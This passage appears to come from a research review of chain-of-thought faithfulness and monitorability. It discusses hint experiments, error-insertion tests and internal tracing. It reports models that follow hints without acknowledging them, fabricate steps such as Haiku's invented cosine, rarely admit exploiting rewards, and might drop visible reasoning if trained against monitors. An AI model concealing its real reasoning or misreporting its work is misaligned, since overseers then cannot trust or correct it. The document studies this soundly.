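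Edits between layers 5 and 19 usually changed the next result, while edits in earlier or later layers mostly didn't. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model checks the chain in its early layers, so it doesn't detect an edit made after that check. Edits in the last layers probably come too late, as on the Dallas question, because the model has already copied the relevant information to other tokens.

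The 73.3% does not measure how much the model normally relies on this step. Attention patterns from other problems are artificial too, and they may stop the model from checking its work. The figure is also for one step in an easy task, and most other steps showed a weaker effect. Kang and colleagues cite research showing that edits can also mislead in the opposite direction, by activating a normally inactive pathway and making an unimportant state look important.

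Their results still affect how we should interpret tests that plant an error in a chain. Gemma-2-9B rarely followed such errors on GSM8K, but it may have relied on the same steps more often when they were correct. Likewise, if we change "Ben is in room 4" to "Ben is in room 7", the chain contradicts the staff list, which may cause the model to check the list again. An answer of 11:00 then shows only how the model handles a wrong room number. The model may still have used the written step to find the meeting in the original run, where nothing contradicted it.

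## When the prompt itself suggests the answer

Planting an error in a chain of thought can change how the model treats the chain. Hint experiments edit the prompt instead. The experimenter adds a suggested answer to a hard question, so the model can answer by lookup rather than having to work the answer out.

The four clues in the staff list's ordering puzzle show that Elif spoke third and David spoke last. If we add the line "A colleague who was there thinks David spoke third," the model can copy David from the prompt, just as it copies Ben's room number. It may still write out a derivation, but any derivation that puts David third must contain an error. Someone who reads only the chain would attribute that error to faulty logic rather than to the colleague's claim.

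### How a hint experiment works

The usual design has four steps:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the model mentions the hint in the chain it wrote in the second run.

The result is an acknowledgement rate:

cases in which the chain mentions the hint / cases in which the model switched

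The third step is meant to select cases where the hint changed the answer, but models also change their answers by chance. The evaluation organisation METR (2025), in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 graduate-level science questions without any hint. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If a hint had given the correct answers, it would have seemed to cause those 16 switches. Hints that point to a wrong answer reduce this problem, because the model is less likely to switch to that particular option by chance.

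The third step also discards most of the data. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* (Meek et al., 2025) reports that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading hint in 67% to 76% of cases, and many did not mention the hint then either. The paper treats this omission as hidden unfaithfulness, which seems too strong. If the hint played no part in the answer, leaving it out doesn't misrepresent the reasoning, and we can't tell from an unchanged answer whether it did.

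### The first results

The method goes back to Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. To create one of their hints, they put several solved examples before the question and reordered the examples' options so that the right answer was always (A). Such hints lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36% on 13 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers and consistently failed to mention the hints.

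Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in 2025, using six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in their experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space does not explain the omissions. Models that learned to exploit hints for reward during reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

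The averages hide large differences between hints. METR reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rate was 60% when the hint was someone's opinion and 0% when it was grading code that contained the answer. METR also found that such rates depend on small details of how the prompt presents the hint, so it would be risky to conclude from these two figures that the model generally acknowledges opinions but not grading code.

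### Twelve open-weight models

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models on 300 MMLU questions and the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints. For each question, all six hints pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong answer.

Five of the hints add text to the prompt. Models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 of the 29,880 runs with these hints (34%). The sixth hint only moves the suggested answer to position (A). Turpin and colleagues set up a pattern across several examples, but a single question has no pattern to notice. Models switched in only 186 of the runs with this hint (3%), which may be no more than ordinary variation.

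The table gives acknowledgement rates for the other five hints, as measured by two methods:

| Hint | What the prompt adds | Switches | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Phrase search, then three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
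| Metadata | Data tags around the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

By the Sonnet judge's count, the overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Models acknowledged using a stolen answer key more often than repeating what was supposedly their own earlier answer. The main contrast was between social pressure, which models acknowledged less, and rule-breaking, which they acknowledged more. Young had expected it to be between subtle and obvious hints.

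The number of active parameters explained only 7% of the variation between models. Young concludes that training method and model family matter more than size. That may be right, but comparing 12 models that differ in many ways at once cannot isolate the effect of training. Models from the same family also differed by 12 to 24 percentage points.

### What counts as acknowledging a hint

DeepSeek-R1's rate of acknowledging hints was 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Chen and colleagues'. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model may have changed between the studies. The studies also used different criteria for deciding whether a chain of thought acknowledges a hint, which alone can change the measured rate substantially.

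Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compares methods on the same 10,276 chains. The Sonnet judge decides whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. The other method in the table first searches the chain for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and counts any match as an acknowledgement. Only chains without a match go to a panel of three language models. The overall acknowledgement rate is 69.7% with the Sonnet judge and 82.6% with the other method.

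The methods disagree most about the professor. The phrase-first method counted 883 chains as acknowledgements that Sonnet rejected, and the reverse happened only twice. The two methods gave the same verdict on 56.5% of these chains. Given how often each one says yes, chance alone would produce about 53.7% agreement. Cohen's kappa expresses the improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement:

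κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

The choice of method also changes which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 by the phrase-first method and seventh by Sonnet's verdicts, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. Young therefore advises against comparing rates across studies that use different classifiers. (A third method, which uses phrases alone, gives 74.4% overall, but its rates for the five hints average about 82% when weighted by the number of cases, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.)

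A model might write, "The professor thinks it's B, but let me work it out," and then argue for B. A phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a judge that looks for stated reliance on the suggestion may not, because the model presents B as its own conclusion. The mention is enough for someone who only wants to know that the prompt contained a suggestion. For faithfulness, the stricter standard seems better, because the model chose B only when the prompt included the professor's suggestion. But Young did not check either method against human labels, so we don't know how well Sonnet applies that standard.

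### Hints that appear in the thinking but not in the answer

Many users of reasoning models read only the final answer, not the thinking section before it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words related to the hint, in 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the hinted answer:

| Where the words appear | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking and answer | 32.4% |
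| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

These figures are rough because the search words can match by accident. The words for the consistency hint include "consistent", so a model that writes "this is consistent with the symptoms" would count as acknowledging the hint. The lists for two other hints include "source" and "evaluation". Thinking sections typically run to thousands of tokens, so they are far more likely than short answers to contain accidental matches. The share of cases where only the thinking acknowledges the hint is therefore probably too high.

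The differences between models are too large for this to explain them all. Here are five of the 12, with Sonnet's verdicts on their chains for comparison:

| Model | Chain acknowledges the hint (Sonnet) | Hint words in the thinking only |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 92.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.9% | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 19.6% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 32.6% |

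The two models whose chains of thought most openly acknowledged the hint almost never mentioned it in their answers, and one of them, gpt-oss-120b, never did in 819 cases. In *Lie to Me*, Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. But the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer and did not ask for reasons, so the hint may be missing only because the replies were little more than a letter and left out the rest of the reasoning too.

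If we count the thinking section as the chain of thought, the chain is not unfaithful just because the final answer omits an influence mentioned there. But someone who sees only the answer can miss that influence.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Hint experiments show that a suggestion changed the answer, but not how it did so. Researchers at Anthropic traced one such case inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke the model's internal states into features, components that respond to something recognisable, such as the number 5 or division by 5. They drew a graph of how the features influenced one another and the output.

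Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. When the prompt contained no suggested answer, the model wrote down a value for the cosine, but the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. In the other version, the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku then wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph showed where this number came from:

1. The model takes the 4 from the user's remark.
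2. It takes the 5 from the problem and from its own written plan to multiply by 5.
3. It divides 4 by 5 and writes the result, 0.8, as the cosine.
4. Multiplying 0.8 by 5 then gives the user's answer.

(The cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.76.)

The researchers checked the graph by suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5, which moved the model away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, Haiku's chain of thought consistently ended at the new answer. But on a problem with a square root that Haiku could work out, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

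This is one artificial example, and the researchers had a good idea of what they would find. The graph also doesn't explain why the model attended to the user's answer. Still, it is direct evidence of a model taking the answer from the prompt and silently computing a step to fit it.

Haiku's final answer may even depend on the invented step. If we changed the written 0.8 to 0.6, Haiku might well answer 3. A test that only edits the chain would then correctly detect this dependence. But the step still misreports where the 0.8 came from, because Haiku divided the user's answer by 5 and presented the result as a cosine.

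### Incomplete or false?

Many chains contain no such giveaway and just leave out the hint. Zaman and Srivastava warn against treating these incomplete accounts as false. In their view, hint experiments test whether a model reports one particular influence, and a chain that omits it can still describe other influences accurately.

The experiments used three chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The hints were a professor's opinion, an answer in metadata, and black squares that marked an option. By the usual standard, at least 80% of the chains of thought were unfaithful for every combination of model, hint and set of questions.

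#### More chances to mention the hint

If models omit the hint only because one chain can't include everything, it should turn up in other chains for the same question. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 chains per question and kept those that ended in the hinted answer. If *n* chains remain and *c* of them mention the hint, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen chains mentions it is

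faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

When the hint was the professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4B scored almost 0.9 with 16 chains, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the other two hints, the score hardly rose as *k* increased. Zaman and Srivastava interpret a rising score as a sign of incompleteness and a flat one as a sign of real unfaithfulness.

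The measure can't really support that distinction, because the score rises with the number of chains sampled whenever some chains mention the hint and others don't. If 16 out of 128 chains mention it, the score is 12.5% for one chain and about 90% for 16. The higher score shows that the model can mention the hint, but someone reading a single chain has only a one-in-eight chance of finding it.

#### Influence through a silent chain

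Their second argument is stronger. They took chains that did not mention the hint and separated its effect on the answer into two parts. In the following formulas, *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, *x* and *c* are the original prompt and chain, and *x*ₕ and *c*ₕ are the versions with the hint:

direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

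Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% without the hint. If adding the hint to the prompt but keeping the original chain of thought raises that probability to 40%, the direct effect is 30 percentage points. If keeping the original prompt but inserting the chain of thought the model wrote with the hint raises it from 10% to 25%, the indirect effect is 15 points.

When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for every model and set of questions, so these chains influenced the answer. With metadata, which states the answer outright, the direct effect was generally larger, as we would expect if the model looks the answer up. With black squares, a less explicit hint, more of the effect ran through the chain.

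The results are evidence against the idea that when a chain of thought omits a hint, it is always a justification that doesn't affect the answer. But they don't show that the chain accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Haiku's false cosine could also have an indirect effect, because a chain that argues for the hinted answer tends to make that answer more likely, however the model arrived at the argument.

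Whether the hint is right also matters. If the colleague had correctly suggested Elif, the model could copy her name and then write a valid derivation from the four clues. Leaving out the colleague would make the chain incomplete, but each step could still be correct. If the colleague suggests David, no valid derivation exists, and the omission hides the reason for a mistake. A low acknowledgement rate is therefore much less worrying for correct hints than for wrong ones. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

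### Hints that take reasoning to use

In most of these experiments the hint states the answer, so a model needs no written steps to use it. METR also tested hints that are themselves small problems. One is a note about a software change that gives the expected answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The model has to count the phrase's 54 characters and add 4,002 to get 4,056.

METR used competition-style maths problems whose whole-number answers are almost impossible to guess, and kept only those that a model had failed in all ten attempts. If the model gave the right answer when given a hint, it had almost certainly used the hint. To measure how hard each of 131 hints was, METR asked the model to decode it immediately, without writing out any reasoning. METR classed a hint as trivial if the model put at least 99% probability on the right number, and as requiring a chain of thought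 if it put 1% or less. Three hints that METR copied from Anthropic's earlier tests were trivial for every model.

METR then applied two standards of faithfulness to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B. The strict standard requires the model to acknowledge that it used a hint. The relaxed standard also accepts a response that writes out every major step of decoding the hint. For example, a model that claims to have seen "8 times 2" in a dream, then adds 7 and answers 23, passes only the relaxed standard.

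Even on hard hints, the models did not reliably meet the strict standard. But they met the relaxed standard more than 97% of the time when they gave the right number a probability of 70% or less without writing out any reasoning. Among 21,272 runs with hints that required a chain of thought, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither wrote out the steps nor mentioned the hint.

#### Detecting the use of a hint

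METR also gave OpenAI's o3 the maths problem, the chain and the answer, but not the prompt with the hint, and asked whether the model had solved the problem honestly. From these, o3 detected 99.3% of the runs that used a hint and correctly classified 96.2% of the honest runs as honest. Harder hints made the chains much more complete, but detection had little room to improve. It was already about 99% for trivial hints, since a chain that omits the hint can still look nothing like a real solution.

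This detection task was easier than many real ones. METR's prompts pushed the models to use hints, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. The hints also came with problems the model couldn't solve, while the honest runs came from problems it could, so o3 may have been partly detecting how hard the problem was. If only one run in a thousand used a hint, o3 would raise about 38 false alarms for every real case, given its error rate on honest runs.

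#### Lookup, reasoning and habit

According to METR, the chains were more complete for the harder hints because the models could not decode those hints without writing. Suppose the staff list came with the remark "The third speaker works in the room with the 14:00 meeting." To use this wrong hint, the model has to work out that the 14:00 meeting is in room 7 and that Clara works there. If it needs to write "room 7", a reader can see that it is using something other than the clues about the talks. If the remark names Clara, the model can copy the name without showing where it came from.

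The point at which using a hint requires written reasoning therefore depends on the model. GPT-6 Astra can follow four or five hops without writing them out, so a hint that forced Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write out its steps may not appear in Astra's chain of thought.

*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot and Hao, 2026) compared simple hints with hints that took computation, using 11 models from six families. It followed an earlier experiment by Emmons and colleagues on Google's Gemini models. With simple hints, models followed the hint without disclosing it 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose the same answer with no hint. With hints that took computation, the largest increase was 5 points. Part of the reason is that models rarely followed the harder hints at all, either because they couldn't decode them or weren't inclined to.

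Dhoot and Hao also compared how accurately each model decoded the hints with and without a chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, for instance, could do multi-digit multiplication without one, while most of the others could not. For every model and type of encoded hint, models left at most 30% of the hints they followed unmentioned, and this share had little or no relation to how much they needed a chain of thought to decode the hint. This suggests that necessity is not the whole explanation, because if it were, models should often have stayed silent about encoded hints they could decode without writing.

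So models seem to write out this kind of work partly from habit. This habit helps anyone reading the chain, but Dhoot and Hao warn that it could disappear if developers trained models against monitors. A model that needs to write its steps is less able to drop them, although it might still learn to write them in a form people can't read.

### Contradictory answers without a hint

Models can also give misleading reasons without a planted hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X. They filtered out ambiguous pairs, so the right answer was always yes to one question in a pair and no to the other.

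One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was further south, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs, and one chain cited the hemispheres as the reason. When asked whether the salt flat was further south, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs, and one chain included the argument that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

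Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched the model's general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question. In the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. These are shares of all pairs, so they are not comparable with rates from hint experiments, which count only cases in which the hint appears to have changed the answer.

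The cause of these contradictions is also less certain. Probes could partly detect the bias towards yes or no before the chain began, which suggests that the models sometimes wrote reasons for an answer they were already likely to give. But Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that reversing a question may also change which facts a model recalls. Each chain could then accurately describe how the model reached that answer, even though the two chains contradict each other.

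## What a chain of thought can be taken to show

Readers of a chain of thought usually want to know whether its steps caused the answer, whether they describe the cause correctly, and what they leave out. Cutting or corrupting the chain gives evidence about only the first question, so our conclusions depend on the combination of results and the chain's content.

### Four cases

| Case | Example | Did the steps cause the answer? | Are they an accurate report? | What is missing? |
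|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps unnecessary, and the chain names the source of the answer | "The list says room 4." | Probably not, since the model can take the answer straight from the list | Yes, if changing Ben's entry changes the answer to match | Nothing a reader is likely to need |
| Steps unnecessary, and the chain narrates a derivation that did not happen | "Ben works with David, and David is in room 4, so Ben must be too." | No | No, even if the answer is right | The real source of the answer |
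| Steps necessary, and the tested step is load-bearing | "Clara speaks first, then Ben", in the ordering puzzle | Yes, at least the tested step | In part: the model used what it wrote, but may have arrived at it differently | Silent work between steps, and whatever influenced the choice of steps |
| Steps necessary as a whole, but single steps can be bypassed | We change Ben's room to 7 in a small model's chain, and it writes "room 4" again and answers 11:00 | Yes as a whole, but the test leaves open whether this step did | The test can't tell, and the step may have been accurate in the original run | The reason the model abandoned the altered step |

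Editing the prompt can distinguish the first two cases, but deleting or corrupting the chain can't. If moving only Ben to room 9 in the prompt changes the answer to 9, while moving only David leaves it at 4, then the model did not work out Ben's room from David's.

Sometimes the prompt contains nothing to edit, so the evidence has to come from inside the model. Barez and colleagues cite an analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used both a memorised pattern for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 and features that calculate the sum. When asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. That method is valid, but it isn't the one the analysis found. But Haiku gave this explanation after answering, so the example doesn't test written steps that the model could have used to reach its answer.

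In the third case, we can trust that the model used the written value, but not necessarily its explanation of where the value came from. Haiku's invented cosine of 0.8 would be an example if changing it changed the answer.

Barez and colleagues give an example of the fourth case, which they call silent error correction. A model finding the perimeter of a 5-12-13 triangle writes that the third side is 16, then uses 13 in the sum without mentioning the change. Following the written steps would give the wrong perimeter. The chain clearly omits something, but we can't tell what. The model may have had the correct answer all along, or it may have recalculated it from the 5 and 12 in the prompt.

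Models can also have several routes to the same result. For example, a model might find the square root of 144 by recalling that 12 × 12 = 144 or by doing the calculation. Barez and colleagues point to research on a "Hydra effect", in which another route takes over when researchers block the first. So even if a model gives the same answer after researchers corrupt a step, it may have relied on that step when it was intact.

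### A worked audit

The numbers in this example are invented. An auditor gives a model 200 questions with four options each, and the model gets 160 right when it writes out its steps. The auditor sets aside the 40 questions the model got wrong, because the auditor is looking for right answers that become wrong without the steps. The model then answers the other 160 again without writing steps and gets 128 right.

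Some of the 128 will be lucky guesses. With the usual correction, the share of the 160 questions that the model can really answer directly is

(0.80 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.73

or about 117 questions. The model therefore seems to need written steps for about 43 questions. The direct run identifies 32 of these, and the other 11 are somewhere among the 128.

Next, the auditor corrupts one step in each of the 160 chains, deletes the text after it and lets the model continue. As a control, the auditor restarts each chain from the same place without the error. We suppose the model gives its original answer in all of these control runs, so random variation does not explain any changed answers in the corrupted runs.

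| Result without steps | Questions | Answer changed by the corrupted step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 32 | 24 | 75% |
| Right | 128 | 6 | 5% |
| All | 160 | 30 | 19% |

The tested step demonstrably shaped 30 of the 160 answers. The difference between the two groups is too large to be due to chance, since the 95% intervals are roughly 58% to 87% for the first group and 2% to 10% for the second.

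The six changes in the second group are no evidence that the model uses steps it does not need, because the lucky guesses could explain them. If about 11 of the 128 questions do require steps, and corruption changes 75% of such answers, we should expect about eight changes from those questions alone. Asking the direct questions several more times, with the options in a different order each time, would show which answers were guesses.

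In eight of the 32 chains in the first group, corrupting the step did not change the answer. These look like the fourth case in the table. The auditor can check this by making the model answer immediately after the corrupted step, so that it can't redo the step in writing.

### Why 19% is not a faithfulness rate

The figure depends heavily on the choice of questions. Suppose the auditor had picked harder ones, so that the model got only 80 of the 160 right without steps, and the rates in the two groups stayed the same. Corruption would then change about 64 answers, or 40%. The model would seem twice as faithful, although it used and reported its steps exactly as before. (The same problem affects any comparison between easy and hard question sets, including those in which errors spread more often as difficulty rose.)

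The 19% is also a lower limit on how often the chain mattered, because the auditor tested only one step per chain. A different step might have affected the answer in some of the other 130 chains.

Most importantly, the test measures whether a step had an effect, not whether it was true. Some of the 30 steps that had an effect could be made up, like the false cosine, and many of the other 130 chains could be as accurate as "The list says room 4". To estimate accuracy, the auditor would have to test individual claims about where an answer came from, as with Ben's and David's rooms.

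### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Barez and colleagues argue that chains of thought are "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". They are not necessary because methods such as activation patching can help explain an answer without any chain. Barez and colleagues are mainly concerned that chains are not sufficient. They worry that people treat a fluent chain as an explanation without checking it, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. In the 2025 version of their survey, 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems presented chains of thought as a way to make a model interpretable.

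One of their hypothetical examples is a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign. If the car's chain of thought reads "no obstacles ahead", engineers may look for a fault in detection when the fault is in classification.

They attribute the problem partly to how transformers work. A model given 24 ÷ 3 may recall the result, recognise it from the multiplication table for 8 and calculate it, all at the same time. A series of sentences can describe at most one of these processes. This is a good argument that chains of thought are usually incomplete, but Zaman and Srivastava's objection to hint experiments implies that an incomplete account need not be false.

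Barez and colleagues see value in a chain of thought that is causal even if it isn't fully faithful. If changing a step changes the answer, the reader at least knows that the step contributed, and the 30 steps in the audit pass this test. But Barez and colleagues warn that rewording a step can produce text unlike anything the model saw in training, which may make the model's behaviour unreliable for reasons unrelated to the step.

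Barez and colleagues also discuss the view that an unfaithful chain can still be useful. A model might copy a diagnosis from a similar case in its training data, then justify it with textbook medicine that a doctor can check. They reply that such justifications may lead to too much trust and hide systematic bias. Both points seem right, because they concern different uses. The doctor can judge the argument without knowing how the model reached the diagnosis, but an engineer who wants to know why the model misdiagnoses certain patients needs the actual cause.

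### Is the reasoning mainly latent?

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, goes further and argues that researchers should stop treating the written text as the main thing to study. Wang separates three possible explanations for why a chain improves answers:

- Reasoning happens mainly in the model's internal states, and the text is a partial view of it.
- Reasoning happens mainly through the content of the written steps.
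- The model benefits mainly from extra computation, in whatever form.

Comparing a model's answers with and without written steps can't separate the effects of the chain's content, the added computation, and the changed internal states, because writing a chain changes all three at once. Wang recommends changing one factor at a time and matching the amount of computation. One such control would be to replace the written steps with filler tokens on the 32 questions in the audit that the model got wrong when answering without steps.

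Wang then compared methods that work on the text, on the internal states or on the amount of computation, at equal cost:

| Questions | Best method worked on | Lead over the next best |
|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems (GSM8K-Platinum) | Internal states | 1.9 points |
| Multi-hop questions (HotpotQA), with success tied to a written search plan | Written steps | 2.3 points |
| Competition maths (MATH) | Amount of computation | 3.4 points |
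| Programming (HumanEval+) | No clear winner | 0.6 points |

Wang also corrupted the text while preserving the relevant internal states, and corrupted the states while preserving the text. Models scored 4.9 points higher on the word problems with the states preserved than with the text preserved, but 1.9 points lower on the multi-hop questions.

The results support Wang's more modest claim that latent reasoning is a sensible default assumption, not a rule for every task. However, the leads are small, and the multi-hop setup forced the answer to depend on the written plan, so we should expect the plan to matter there. Text and states are also not fully separate, because once a model has written a step, its later states contain information from that step. Llama 3.1 8B could answer only 9% of similar word problems directly, so for such a model, the states that lead to the answer must usually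 draw on what it has written.

Even if Wang is right about where most reasoning happens, a particular chain of thought may or may not be accurate. For example, "Ben is in room 4" can be a correct report of a value that the model computed without writing out the steps.

### Necessity and propensity

The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives two reasons why a model's reasoning might appear in its chain of thought. The model may be unable to do the task without writing (*necessity*), or it may tend to write its thoughts down even when it doesn't need to (*propensity*).

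The argument from necessity rests on what the paper calls the externalised reasoning property: on hard enough tasks, a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand what it writes. The need for working memory follows from the architecture. That people can understand the chain is an observation about current models, which learn from human text to use words roughly as people do. The property doesn't guarantee that all the relevant reasoning appears in the chain. For example, a model could write out the difficult steps of a task without mentioning its motive.

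The distinction matters most when a chain contains nothing suspicious. If a model writes "Let's hack", a phrase the paper quotes from real chains, the reader learns something whether or not the model needed to write it. The absence of such a phrase is much weaker evidence. The paper concludes that where a model doesn't need to think out loud, monitoring can catch some misbehaviour but can't provide strong evidence of safety. In the audit, we could infer more from a clean chain on the 32 questions the model failed when answering directly than on the other 128.

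The paper points out that hint tests and corruption tests don't show whether a model writes out its reasoning because it has to or out of habit. Comparing direct answers with answers given after a chain of thought at least identifies the tasks where writing is necessary. METR found that models wrote out the hints they could not decode silently, which fits the view that they did so out of necessity, although habit may also have played a part.

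How hard a task is depends on the model. According to the data in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, Astra correctly answered 97% of the grade-school word problems in GSM1k without written steps, and all 1,000 lookup questions with up to ten hops. GPT-5.5 scored 84% and 63% on the same two tests. Astra solved only 31% of sudoku puzzles and 15% of KenKen, another number puzzle, without written steps. So when Astra writes a chain for a word problem, it usually doesn't need one to get the answer, but it does seem to need one for most of the number puzzles.

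A looped architecture could also weaken the argument from necessity, because it lets a model do more sequential computation without writing. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses such a design. The safety experts it interviewed worried less about the effect on Astra than about OpenAI setting a precedent.

### Four properties that need separate evidence

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, separate four properties that researchers often run together:

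| Property | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Can an observer see the reasoning text? | Access to the text |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | Does the text reflect the computation that produced the answer? | Probes, together with interventions on internal states |
| Mechanistic localizability | Can researchers isolate a compact part of the model that controls the behaviour? | Interventions that change the behaviour predictably |
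| Behavioural monitorability | Can a given monitor detect the behaviour? | Accuracy on new cases, compared with a simple baseline |

A user may see the raw chain, a summary of it, or only an explanation in the final answer. Li, Ma and colleagues note that a summary can remove the hesitation and backtracking in the original, or make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. If the user sees only a summary, none of the tests described here would apply directly to the text they read.

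#### A monitor that fails

In the first of their two case studies, they examine whether a monitor's failure is a sign of unfaithful reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B analysed 200 pieces of code for security flaws. Probes could detect from its internal states whether the text contained steps such as identifying a vulnerability, with scores of 0.84 to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. But the states were recorded while the model reread its own analysis, and classifiers that used only the text did about as well, so the probes may just have picked up what the model was reading.

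An intervention provided somewhat better evidence. Li, Ma and colleagues removed the variation along the probe's direction for "identifies a vulnerability" while the model wrote. This changed 15 of 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. The difference is borderline significant (*p* = 0.051), and in 23 of the 59 cases a program could not read at least one of the two verdicts, so the count may miss some changes.

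Three OpenAI models then acted as a jury. They received the code, the chain, the answer and a reference solution, and rated each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. For the 14-billion-parameter model, their ratings matched the human label 42% of the time, while always choosing "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time. The jury accepted one analysis which claimed that null characters inside a string would cause a buffer overflow. The overflow could not happen that way, because the functions involved all stop at the same null character.

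Two human experts who worked from the same material agreed moderately well with each other, so the jury had trouble with the subject matter, and its failure is not evidence that the chains were unfaithful. The 42% is not a general measure of such juries, because the researchers deliberately chose a test set with many monitor errors. When the jury only had to separate correct analyses from all others, it scored 66%, which was not significantly above the 53% baseline. It also had to judge whether the analysis was right, which is harder than noticing, for example, that a model mentions a hint.

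#### A monitor that succeeds

The second case study is about whether success shows that researchers understand the behaviour. The same model answered 398 exam questions with and without a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong option. On 48 questions, it answered correctly without the remark but chose the professor's option with it.

A GPT-5.4 monitor correctly classified all 22 cases in a balanced test set. But it had the answer key, and every switched answer in the set was wrong while every other answer was right. A rule that checked only the answer against the key would also have scored 22 out of 22. The result shows that switched answers are easy to spot under these conditions, but it doesn't show that the chain of thought helped the monitor spot them.

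Li, Ma and colleagues then used activation patching to search for the place in the model where the professor's opinion takes effect. They copied internal states from the run without the remark into the run with it, and measured how much of the original preference for the right answer returned:

*R* = (*m*ₚₐₜ𝒸ₕₑ𝒹 − *m*ₕᵢₙₜ) / (*m*ₙₒ ₕᵢₙₜ − *m*ₕᵢₙₜ)

Here *m* is the score of the right answer minus the score of the professor's option. If *m* is 3 without the remark, −2 with it and 1 after patching, *R* is 3/5, or 0.6. A site that controls the switch should have a higher *R* in cases where the answer changed than in matched cases where it did not. The researchers found such a difference in only one of seven tests, a broad search over layers and tokens, and it did not replicate when they tested the selected sites on other cases.

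The chains mentioned the professor in 73% of the selected cases, but this does not establish whether they were faithful. The influence may be spread across the model, or the patching methods may have missed it.

#### Which conclusions the evidence permits

Li, Ma and colleagues propose that researchers list the links a conclusion requires: from the model's computation to the chain, from the chain to the answer, and from both to the monitor's verdict. A conclusion is *licensed* if the evidence supports every required link, *conditionally licensed* if at least one link is only an assumption, and *not licensed* if researchers tested a link and found no support for it.

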